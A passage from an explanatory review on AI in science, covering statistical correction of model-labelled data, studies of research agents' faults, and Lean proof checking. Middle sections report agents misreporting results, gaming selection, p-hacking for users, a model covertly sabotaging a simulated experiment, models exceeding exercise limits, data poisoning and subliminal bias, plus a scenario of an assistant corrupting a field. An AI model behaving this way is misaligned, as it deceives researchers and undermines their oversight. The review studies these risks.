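People and models also tended to struggle with the same texts. In the first seven studies, a model matched one coder's label about 89% of the time when the other two coders agreed with each other, but 66% when they did not. Clearer instructions helped both people and models. For one task, rewriting the instructions raised agreement between people from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models came close to 0.64.

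Nakamura and colleagues make a strong case that human labels are not automatically ground truth. But they acknowledge that their human benchmark was probably low, because the coders had no training and did not discuss difficult cases. High agreement is also weak evidence that a model is unbiased, because a model can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still make most of its mistakes in group B.

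Ambiguous texts may account for some of the wrong conclusions that Baumann's team counted. The team removed texts on which human labellers disagreed, but it could not do this for over a dozen tasks that had only one trusted label per text.

### Correcting the estimate with hand labels

Researchers can keep a model's labels and correct the resulting estimate if they also label some of the texts by hand. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method for this that doesn't require an accurate model or knowledge of why the model makes mistakes.

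To estimate the share of hostile posts, the model first labels all *N* posts. Its label *f* is 1 for hostile and 0 for harmless. People then label a random sample of *n* posts, which gives each one a hand label *Y*. This is a kind of random audit, a check of randomly chosen outputs that estimates how wrong the whole set is. The corrected estimate is

average of *f* over all *N* posts + average of (*Y* − *f*) over the *n* hand-labelled posts.

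The first term is the rate according to the model, and the second estimates how far that rate is from the truth. In group A, the model wrongly flags 4% of all posts and misses 2%, so the correction is −2 points on average. In group B, it wrongly flags 8% and misses 2%, so the correction is −6 points on average. The corrected rates are 22 − 2 = 20% in group A and 26 − 6 = 20% in group B, which removes the false gap between them.

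The researcher must estimate the correction separately for each group. A single correction for all posts would be −4 points, which would give 18% and 22% and leave the false gap unchanged.

Any one random sample will give a correction that is slightly too high or too low. The variance of the corrected estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is approximately

Var(*f*)/*N* + Var(*Y* − *f*)/*n*.

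The first part is the uncertainty in the average of the model's labels. Var(*f*) measures how much those labels vary from post to post, and dividing by a large *N* makes this part small. The second part is the uncertainty in the correction. Var(*Y* − *f*) measures how much the model's errors vary, and would be zero for a perfect model. The second part usually matters more because *n* is much smaller than *N*.

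Suppose people label 500 of the 10,000 posts in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Var(*f*) | 0.172 | 0.192 |
| Var(*Y* − *f*) | 0.060 | 0.096 |
| Var(*f*)/10,000 | 0.000017 | 0.000019 |
| Var(*Y* − *f*)/500 | 0.000119 | 0.000193 |
| Standard error of the corrected rate | 1.2 points | 1.5 points |

Adding the variances of the two groups gives a standard error of 1.9 points for the gap. The next table shows the result that each of three ways to estimate the gap would give on average.

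| Labels used | Estimated gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | 4 points | 2.8 to 5.2 |
| 500 hand labels per group only | 0 points | −5.0 to 5.0 |
| Both, with the correction | 0 points | −3.7 to 3.7 |

A researcher would need about 920 hand labels per group to get the same precision without the model. If the model labelled a million posts per group, the interval would narrow only to about ±3.5 points, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the correction.

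A corrected interval is wider, so researchers will miss more real effects. In this example, the corrected test would detect a true gap of four points only a little over half the time, compared with about a third of the time for a test using hand labels alone.

The simple formula can also give a less precise estimate than the hand labels alone. Suppose only 2% of posts are hostile and the model has the same error rates as in group A. The model is still about 95% accurate, but Var(*Y* − *f*) is 0.049, whereas the variance of the hand labels is 0.020. The corrected interval would be about 1.6 times as wide as one based only on the hand labels.

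### Design-based supervised learning

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) develops a closely related method for regressions, which can relate a label to several characteristics of a text or its author at once. Angelopoulos and colleagues also extend their method to regression. The researcher knows the probability *π* that people will label each text by hand. A second model learns from the hand-labelled texts to make a prediction, *g*, of each text's correct label from the language model's label and other information. The method trains this model on some of the hand-labelled texts and applies it to others, so that it never predicts a label it was trained on.

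Each text then gets a corrected value, called a pseudo-outcome:

*g* + (*R*/*π*)(*Y* − *g*),

where *R* is 1 if people labelled the text and 0 if they did not. A text without a hand label keeps its prediction. For a text with one, the formula adds the prediction's error, multiplied by 1/*π*. If people label 500 of 10,000 posts, *π* is 0.05 and the multiplier is 20. A harmless post with a prediction of 1 gets the value 1 + 20 × (0 − 1) = −19. This makes no sense for a single post, but that post also stands in for about 19 others that nobody checked, so the average comes out right. The researcher then runs the regression on these values.

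If *g* is the language model's label and every text has the same chance of being hand-labelled, the average pseudo-outcome equals the simple corrected estimate above. The main practical advantage of the newer formula is that it allows these chances to differ. A researcher could hand-label a larger share of the posts in group B, or of the posts the model flagged, as long as every post's chance is known and above zero.

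Egami and colleagues showed that even accurate labels need correction. In a simulation where labels were 90% accurate, 95% confidence intervals based on uncorrected labels contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also tested the correction method on 18 real datasets. In one, about misinformation, the language model was 78% accurate. Estimates of how common misinformation was had a typical error of 9.2 points using the model's uncorrected labels, 5.0 points using 100 hand labels alone, and 4.3 points when the method combined the two. On a task where the model was only 61% accurate, adding its labels to the hand labels reduced the typical error only from 5.0 points to 4.9.

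Baumann's team tested this method and a related one, and its results were less favourable. Both methods greatly reduced false positives, but they raised the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points compared with simply mixing hand and model labels. On average, 1,000 hand labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions than any method that used a model, although the risk of a wrong conclusion was still about 20%. Egami's team had measured how close the estimates were to the truth, while Baumann's team judged methods by their conclusions about statistical significance, which can change when an estimate moves only slightly. A researcher who can get 1,000 hand labels should therefore check whether the model's labels add any precision before using them.

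### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the hand-labelled texts represent the rest. If people label only posts that are easy to judge, they will leave out the slang that the model misreads in group B. They will then find few mistakes, and the correction will leave most of the false gap in place. The same can happen if they label last year's posts and apply the correction to this year's.

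Using the same hand labels to choose a prompt and calculate the correction can also make the model look more accurate than it is, as choosing models by their test scores did in Roth's experiments. Researchers can avoid this by using a separate set of labels to choose the prompt. A correction doesn't prevent selective reporting either. As Thomas and colleagues point out, someone can still try many models and prompts and publish the corrected result they like best.

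Wrong hand labels are harder to deal with, because both methods correct the model towards the human labellers' decisions. If the labellers also misread the slang and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless posts in group B, but none in A, the corrected rates will be 20% for A and 24% for B. The false gap of four points then returns, with the apparent support of human judgment.

Some texts may have no correct label. Hansen (2026) proposes a test for cases without a reliable human benchmark. A language model tries to reconstruct a passage from its labels without changing the meaning. Success would suggest that the labels preserve what matters in the text, but it would not show that labelling mistakes are equally common in two groups.

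Nakamura and colleagues instead calculate a range. They count every ambiguous text first as harmless and then as hostile, using disagreement between models and a random sample of human judgments to estimate how many texts are ambiguous. Suppose 17% of posts in group A and 19% in group B are clearly hostile, and another 6% in each are ambiguous. The true rate would lie between 17% and 23% in A and between 19% and 25% in B. Group B could be up to eight points more hostile than A or up to four points less. Only a clearer definition of hostility, not more posts, could narrow that range.

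## AI research assistants that err or pursue other aims

A researcher who uses a model to label texts still chooses the data, runs the statistics and writes the paper. Research agents can do all of this. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a search engine or a computer that runs code, and works in a loop so it can act on its own results. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, describe one system that wrote complete papers for about $15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. They warn that an early error can grow at later stages. Each step builds on the previous one, so an unchecked error can spread through a study before anyone else sees it.

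### Four faults in two early systems

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults. They invented a task so that neither system could recall the answers from its training data. The systems had to develop a method that learns a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting rows of coloured shapes. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

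To test whether AI research systems pick benchmarks that favour them, Luo and colleagues asked systems to choose four of 20 datasets, which were divided into five levels of difficulty. The datasets had random names, but the systems could see the best previous score on each and so could identify the easy ones by their high scores. The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest level 47% of the time, compared with 18% when the scores were hidden. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and took the first four datasets listed in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice.

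To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20 or 30% of the test labels, so a score much above 80 or 70%, respectively, would suggest that the system had used the test answers. Neither system did so, but both sometimes replaced the data or used only part of it. The AI Scientist v2 did this in five of 20 runs, and in four of those it reported an accuracy of 97 to 100%. Some of the resulting papers did not mention the change.

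To test for metric misuse, Luo and colleagues gave the systems two equally valid measures of success, but the wrong labels had lowered the scores on one of them. They found no sign that either system favored the measure with the better result, and the choices were arbitrary. When one particular measure came first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported only that one in all 20 runs, even when it gave the worse result. The AI Scientist v2 reported other measures instead of these two in 16 of 40 runs.

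The last test checked whether the systems used test scores to choose among experiments. Both systems run several experiments and pick the most promising one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues gave them five candidates, ranked by performance on the training data and on validation data, which researchers set aside for choosing between models. They then reversed the test scores, so that the weakest candidate had the best test score. A system that chose properly would ignore the test scores and make the same choice as before.

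| Candidate chosen | Test scores match the ranking | Test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2: strongest | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2: weakest | 0% | 49% |
| Agent Laboratory: strongest | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: weakest | 1% | 10% |

This was among the most damaging kinds of leakage in Roth's experiments. The designers of both systems had given the selection step access to the test scores, which is enough to explain it without assuming any intent to deceive. The task was artificial and the models date from 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. But any system that ranks its own experiments by their final results will have the same fault.

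### What logs and code added

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a reader could detect these faults. For each fault, they had a language model audit 200 projects, half of which had the fault. Given only the finished paper, the model was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time, catching 78% of the faulty projects but wrongly flagging 30% of the sound ones.

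The paper alone revealed so little because it describes only the experiments the system chose to report. If an agent runs five experiments and writes up the one with the best test score, a reviewer sees one well-described experiment and no reason to object. The log also records the other four, and the code shows whether test cases got into the training set. With both the log and the code, the auditor's accuracy on leakage rose from 46% to 80%. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise found the leaks in the civil war papers only by working through the code.

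The 74% figure may be too high. Leakage and misused metrics rarely occurred naturally, so Luo and colleagues inserted some examples by hand, and inserted faults may be easier to spot. A stronger auditor would probably find more faults from the paper, but it could not recover an experiment the paper leaves out.

### Newer agents and misplaced numbers

Current agents write much better papers, but many of these papers still misdescribe the work behind them. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, most from US national laboratories, to propose 15 follow-ups to their own papers and state what a good follow-up must contain. Nine agents each attempted all 15. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check. The text did not match the code in 90 papers, the reported numbers contradicted the records in 85, and 68 claimed work the agent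 had not done.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it may have favoured its own work. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. It passed 12, where GPT-6 Astra had passed six, but still rated the OpenAI agents highest. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the count of 114 failed papers, which also depends on a strict rule that fails a paper for a single failed item.

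To learn what was wrong with the numbers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues also labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers by hand, and found 53 results without proper support. Of these, 47 were real values from the wrong experiment, measure or run. One paper gave a standard deviation as an average error, and another credited its new method with a score from the method it was meant to beat. After adjusting for how they had sampled the claims, the team estimated that about four in five unsupported numbers were of this kind. Results typed directly into the code were very rare. Most of the unsupported numbers do appear somewhere in the agent's files, so a program that only checks whether they are there would miss them.

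The agents often failed to notice such problems when they reviewed their own work. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts and found overly lenient checking in 58. In one attempt, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments off its schedule, then wrote a completion check based on the same schedule. The check reported that all 41 experiments were complete.

False results can also shape the rest of a run. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) analysed the records of agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model. Of the results that the agents read as improvements, only 16% really beat the best result so far, but the agents built on 91% in later experiments. The pattern was weaker in a chip design task, where 29% of the claimed improvements were real and the agents built on 52% of the claimed improvements. In that task, they built at least as often on results they had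 judged to be no improvement.

Some work by AI agents has held up well so far. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) let groups of agents work for weeks on optimisation theory and physical science. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they estimate that checking everything would take months. Much of the work was theoretical, and a computer had verified some of the proofs, a check that is not possible for most data analysis.

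### Random mistakes and shared biases

A research agent can give a wrong output because it makes a random mistake, has a bias that all copies of the model share, agrees with what the user hopes to find, or pursues a goal that the user did not set. Any of these could produce the same wrong number, but they do different amounts of damage when many scientists use the same tool.

Random mistakes do the least harm across many studies, but fewer of agents' careless errors are random than one might expect. Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention a paper that claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another that claimed ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks although none passed verification. Errors like these make a study look more complete or successful than it was.

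A shared bias, such as Agent Laboratory's tendency to favor the first items on a list, produces similar errors for many users. Mo cites a study in which 35% of the code written by language models was less robust than code written by people. More than 90% of the weaknesses came from missing checks on conditions, such as whether a value is valid. Code without such a check may run normally and return a wrong result.

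A bias can also pass from one model to another through data that look harmless. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a liking for owls and had it write lists containing only numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls. Removing suspicious content from training data would therefore not reliably remove a bias. The preference passed between models that had started from the same base model, but generally not between models that had started from different ones. The experiment did not involve research tasks, so it shows only a possible way for bias to enter science.

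Outsiders might also plant a bias on purpose. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a model's training text with medical misinformation. The model then gave harmful medical answers more often but did as well as unaltered models on standard medical benchmarks. Good average scores are thus weak evidence that a model is unbiased about a particular drug or vaccine.

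### Finding what the user hopes for

The best evidence that agents give users the result they want comes from *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026). The researchers gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a statistically significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 88% of the time. The highest rate among the four was 98%.

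A single test planned in advance would be significant only 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of *k* independent tests is significant is 1 − 0.95^*k*, which reaches 54% at about 15 tests and 88% at about 41. The agents may have run fewer tests, but their searches distorted the results as much as that many independent tests would.

Gunsilius and colleagues can measure this distortion because an agent, unlike a person, can repeat a study with no memory of the first attempt. They run the agent again on many subsamples of the data and record how often it picks the same analysis. If there is no real effect, the p-value of an analysis fixed in advance falls at or below any given value *p* with probability *p*. Among the cases where the agent picks that analysis, the probability becomes

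*p* × Pr(picked, given a p-value of *p* or less) / Pr(picked) = *λp*.

The multiplier *λ* is 1 if the agent's choice of analysis does not depend on the result. If the agent picks an analysis 2.4 times as often when the result looks good as it does overall, *λ* is 2.4, and a reported p-value of 0.03 is corrected to about 0.07, which is no longer significant. In simulations, this correction brought the rate of false findings close to 5%. It does not account for a human user who keeps changing the instructions until a good result appears.

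The request for a compelling finding invited the agents to search, so the rates of 54 to 98% do not apply to ordinary use. But an agent may select results even when it tries not to. With data on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it picked its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. With data from a well-known minimum wage study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to the same analysis whatever the result.

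Agents can also distort a conclusion while barely changing the estimates. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) had agents test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Some runs included an instruction to choose the defensible approach whose result was closest to the hypothesis. With that instruction, the share of Claude Code's estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis rose only from 19% to 26%, but its overall verdict flipped. A reader who saw only the verdict would therefore have been misled more than one who saw the estimates. OpenAI's Codex showed almost no change in its estimates.

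*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) gives an example from a study of nut-cracking. The AI agent found no significant effect of age or of receiving help. One of its models showed no significant effects at all, while another showed a significant difference between the sexes. The agent answered "Yes" when asked whether there was a relationship.

But agents do not always report success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days to answer the main question of each of two unpublished papers and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Both agents reported that their ideas had failed. The original researchers rejected both attempts, and one weakness was that the agents had tested their ideas on too little data. An agent that only told people what they wanted to hear would probably have claimed a positive result.

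### Goals the user did not set

In a common, mild form of this problem, the user wants a better method, but the agent raises the score used to measure progress without improving the method. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that the highest-scoring runs of coding agents were disproportionately those that had broken the rules, so a researcher who keeps only the best run will tend to select one that broke them. The agents' gains also shrank by two thirds on data from a later year than the one they had tuned their programs on.

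Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a similar case from InnovationEval, a 2026 study. Agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best one for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. The agents' own records showed that they knew they were doing this. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the evaluators removed the disallowed selection.

Anthropic's assessment of September 2026 describes more serious behaviour by Claude models, which in four incidents gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic found that they tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real, and that they were willing to cause harm to complete the task. It found no attempt to conceal what they had done and no goal beyond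 the exercise.

The assessment makes it more plausible that a research agent would explain away evidence that keeps it from finishing a task, such as a failed control experiment or an implausible value. But it does not show how often this happens in research. In the exercises, the models were told to attack a target, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The company also searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, but it searched for signs of internet access and would not have found a distorted data analysis.

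The models pursued their assigned task too hard, so the incidents are not evidence of hidden aims either. They do show how difficult it is to establish a model's motive. Anthropic first reported that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It later withdrew that explanation, which had rested largely on the models' own stated reasoning. The reasons a research agent gives in its log should be treated with the same caution.

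Evidence of an agent secretly working against its users in research comes only from simulations. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) were deliberately looking for such failures when they developed the fictional laboratory scenario in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In 11 of 20 runs, one model covertly undermined an experiment it had objected to. Another model did so once, and ten others never did.

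### How a misaligned assistant could corrupt a field

A misaligned assistant is an AI system that pursues something other than what its users intend. Scientific conclusions depend on some steps much more than others, so a misaligned assistant that prepares data and writes code for many research teams could arguably corrupt a whole field with a few errors in the steps that matter most.

Suppose an assistant labels 10,000 posts from each of two groups, A and B, and 20% of the posts in each group are truly hostile. It gets 200 of the 20,000 labels wrong, so it is 99% accurate. If the errors are scattered at random, the measured rate of hostility rises by about 0.6 points in both groups and the gap stays near zero. If all 200 errors are harmless posts in group B labelled hostile, the measured rates are 20% for group A and 22% for group B. That gap is about 3.5 standard errors from zero, which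 most journals would accept as a clear finding. A person who checked 100 labels at random would expect to find one error, and it would look like an ordinary mistake.

The damage grows if other studies reuse the result, as happened with the microbe counts and the civil war data. Those errors were accidental, but an assistant could do similar harm deliberately by altering one shared dataset or one widely used piece of code.

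A deliberate error would also be hard to tell from an accidental one. Agents already attach real numbers to the wrong experiments, so a deliberate swap would look like another accident. A researcher who found it would correct the number and have little reason to suspect the assistant's other work.

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls nature "honest", meaning that it does not try to deceive scientists. Scientific methods mostly guard against noise and researchers' own bias, and they offer less protection against a collaborator that chooses where to err. King lists the automation of error among the dangers of AI scientists.

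The argument requires strong assumptions, though. The assistant would have to recognise which steps a conclusion depends on, hide its interference, and bias its work in the same direction across thousands of separate tasks. Copies of a model could do this without communicating, since they share the same training, but there is no evidence yet of a model that keeps such an aim across ordinary research tasks.

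### Replication, practical use and the lack of a known case

One reply is that science corrects itself because independent teams repeat important work. This protects best against false results that many people care about. A misaligned assistant would therefore face a trade-off, because the results most worth corrupting are also the most likely to be checked.

Replication is often a weaker safeguard than it seems. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites an attempt to repeat 18 published studies centred on language models. The attempt did not fully reproduce any of the studies whose code would run. Rerunning the original code can also repeat the original error. *Beyond the Text* (2026) found mismatches between claims and code in 28 of 96 projects by research agents, including seven that involved leakage. In eight projects, the code reproduced the reported numbers but used a different method from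 the one described. A new team that collects new data is much better protected, unless it uses the same assistant to analyse the data.

Another reply is that false results fail when people try to use them. A protein designed on a false prediction will not fold, and a drug that does nothing will fail in a trial. This is a strong defence in engineering and much laboratory science, though the failure may come only after years of wasted work. It is weaker for claims that nobody puts to practical use, such as an explanation of why civil wars begin. It also misses false negatives. If an assistant made a useful drug look ineffective, researchers would probably abandon the drug and never learn of the mistake.

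Nobody has documented a case in which a misaligned assistant corrupted a field. The errors in the civil war, cancer and enzyme research had ordinary causes. The faults in the 135 agent-written papers also look like careless reporting, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues found few signs of outright cheating. Carelessness and a tendency to find what the user wants are so far much better established threats to research than hidden aims.

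The lack of a known case is less reassuring than it would be for an older technology, because regular use of coding agents is recent and errors can take years to correct. Gunsilius and colleagues cite an early 2026 survey in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of the economists among them, regularly used coding agents. *Nature* took four years to retract the cancer microbiome paper. Still, people who fear hidden corruption cannot treat the absence of evidence as a sign that the corruption is well hidden, because then no finding could count against their view.

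Researchers could test whether an assistant's errors reflect a hidden aim by giving it the same data many times while changing what the user hopes to find. Random errors would favor no particular result, while errors made to please the user would favor the result the user hoped for. Errors that favored the same result whatever the user wanted would suggest a shared bias or a hidden aim. A hidden aim would be the more likely explanation if those errors also clustered at the steps that decide the conclusion and became rarer when the assistant had reason to expect a check.

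## Mathematics, where a computer can check the output

If an AI assistant writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a small program can check every step, and the result does not depend on who wrote the proof or why. Mathematicians can therefore often avoid looking for a pattern in the assistant's errors, which researchers otherwise have to do when they suspect it of a hidden aim.

Mathematicians needed computers to check proofs in 2026 because AI produced them faster than people could read them. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with the AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime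 numbers. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge published the proof only as code, about 17 million lines of it. Written versions were too long to publish, at more than 250,000 pages, which would take 34 years to read at 20 pages a day.

### How Lean checks a proof

Alpöge's code is in Lean, the proof-checking system most popular with mathematicians. Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. Checking it in Lean involves four things:

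1. **A definition.** A natural number *n* is even if there is a natural number *k* with *n* = *k* + *k*.
2. **A formal statement.** For all natural numbers *m* and *n*, if *m* and *n* are even, then *m* + *n* is even. At this stage Lean checks only that the statement makes sense, not that it is true.
3. **A proof.** Since *m* and *n* are even, there are numbers *a* and *b* with *m* = *a* + *a* and *n* = *b* + *b*. The proof offers *a* + *b* as the number the definition asks for, and uses known theorems about addition to show that *m* + *n* = (*a* + *b*) + (*a* + *b*).
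4. **The kernel.** This small program goes through the finished proof and accepts an inference only if it follows from a definition, an axiom or a theorem already proved. If the proof had offered *a* + *b* + 1 instead, the last equation would not follow and the kernel would reject it.

Most proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions (Hales, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026). Reusing one of these theorems is much safer than reusing a protein's function label, because the kernel has checked the theorem and checks that each new use meets the theorem's conditions. Mathematicians can therefore split a problem into pieces, solve them separately and combine the solutions with confidence (Quanta Magazine, *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, 2026).

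Authors can leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", which Lean treats as an extra axiom. A single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so readers can find such gaps. The Lean reference manual classes AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed with proofs that may have been written to deceive, and recommends a further check with a tool called Comparator. Someone trustworthy first writes a file containing only the statement. Comparator then confirms that the submitted theorem matches that statement exactly, including the definitions, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the chosen kernels accept it.

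### The cost of a Fourier transform

The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and MRI scanners and mobile phones use it constantly. Since 1965 the standard algorithm has needed about *N* log *N* operations for *N* samples. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI proved that fewer are enough in the usual theoretical model. For any ε above zero, *N*(log *N*)^(1/2 + ε) operations are enough, and at least a constant times *N*√(log *N*) are required.

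In *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, Maier (2026) explains what the machine-checked proof covers. The formal statement is short enough to read. It defines an operation as a weighted sum of two earlier values, and the complexity of a transform as the smallest number of operations that computes it exactly. Maier found that this statement matches the paper. Within a day, a blogger had rebuilt the proof on a home computer in about four hours and found no gaps and no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. The blogger also changed the exponent in the statement from 1/2 to 1/3, and the comparison correctly failed, which showed that the tool did not accept every statement.

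The paper also draws a conclusion about multiplying polynomials, which the formal proof does not cover. The theorem counts only operations, not the time a real computer spends moving data, and it allows numbers too large or delicate to use in practice. With a million samples, the saving could be at most fourfold or fivefold, because log *N* is then roughly 20 and √(log *N*) roughly 4.5. The theorem is correct, but it does not imply that scanners will be faster.

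### When the formal statement says something else

Comparator checks whether two formal statements are the same, but not whether either one matches what a mathematician meant. A statement that uses subtraction, for example, can differ from the intended meaning. The natural numbers in Lean are 0, 1, 2 and so on, with no negative numbers, so Lean defines subtraction on them to stop at zero, which makes 0 − 1 equal 0.

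Suppose someone wants to state in Lean that every even number *n* from 6 upwards is the sum of two primes, which is part of Goldbach's conjecture. They write that for every such *n* there are primes *p* and *q* with (*p* + *q*) − *n* = 0. This would be correct in ordinary arithmetic, but subtraction in Lean's natural numbers gives 0 whenever the result would be negative. The statement therefore means only that *p* + *q* is no larger than *n*, which is always true when *p* = *q* = 3.

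| *n* | (3 + 3) − *n*, ordinary arithmetic | (3 + 3) − *n*, Lean's natural numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | −2 | 0 |
| 20 | −14 | 0 |

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, submitted a misleading statement of this kind to Comparator, and all six kernel checks accepted the proof. The result was correct, because the proof does establish the statement. But 3 + 3 equals only one of the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis tested. Trying the statement on a single number, such as 20, is enough to expose the fault.

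Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example of the opposite error in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. A careless version in Lean lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any natural numbers, and is false because all three can be 0. This kind of slip is less dangerous than one that makes a statement easier to prove. Lean should reject any proof of the false statement, but it would accept a proof of the easier one, and nobody would have a reason to look again. Still, if people asked an AI system to prove or refute the false version, the system could correctly refute it, and someone might announce a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

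People therefore still have to read the statement, which can take a long time. Buzzard reports that one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The start-up Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The meaning of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the proof succeeded. This is reasonable evidence, because the theorem would have been false if a faulty definition had left a real group off the list. It is weaker evidence that no definition is too broad.

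Sometimes nobody intended the formal statement to match the paper's main claim. About 290 of the results in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code, but in around 38 of these the code does not state the main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside a title could easily assume that the main theorem was checked.

The Riemann hypothesis was easier because Mathlib already contained a statement of it. Buzzard had proposed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four within a day.

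| Question | What was done for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid? | Several kernels, in different programming languages, accepted it |

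Only the first answer depends on human judgment about mathematics. Number theorist Michael Rubinstein also ran a separate check of all 175,187 files and published the formal statements with an explanation of why they have the intended meaning.

### Bugs in the checker

A kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independently written checker. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that the proof passed because of two unrelated bugs, one in each program. Lean's developers pushed a fix for the kernel bug an hour after it was reported. The nanoda bug had been fixed a week earlier, but the check used an older version.

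De Moura, who created Lean, concludes that independent checkers still work if people keep them up to date. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is more skeptical and knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. That criticism of their record is fair, but a second checker can still be useful because a false proof has to get past both it and the kernel.

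Lean's developers have since added a kernel called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Claude wrote both under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. This assurance is partly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof and Claude also helped find the Riemann proof. But checkers written by other people accepted the Riemann proof as well. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

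### Results without a formal proof

More than half of the October papers came without Lean code, so mathematicians have to referee them in other ways. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that by 10 October, four days after the release, three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs. They consider repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics. Buzzard says that a sign error caused the three withdrawals and that none of the three papers had been formalised. This is only weak evidence that formalising helps, because if about 60% of the papers had no Lean code, three papers picked at random would all lack it about a fifth of the time.

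Errors can spread through unformalised mathematics as they do in other sciences. OpenAI's 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem, about whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release, so a mistake in either could undermine it.

AI also helps people referee papers. On the day Alpöge's proof appeared, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis written by a person, Alessandro Masullo. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. Referees can also formalise a paper, which used to be far too slow for refereeing. Hales says that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, used AI to formalise a major theorem on fluid flow in about 48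 hours.

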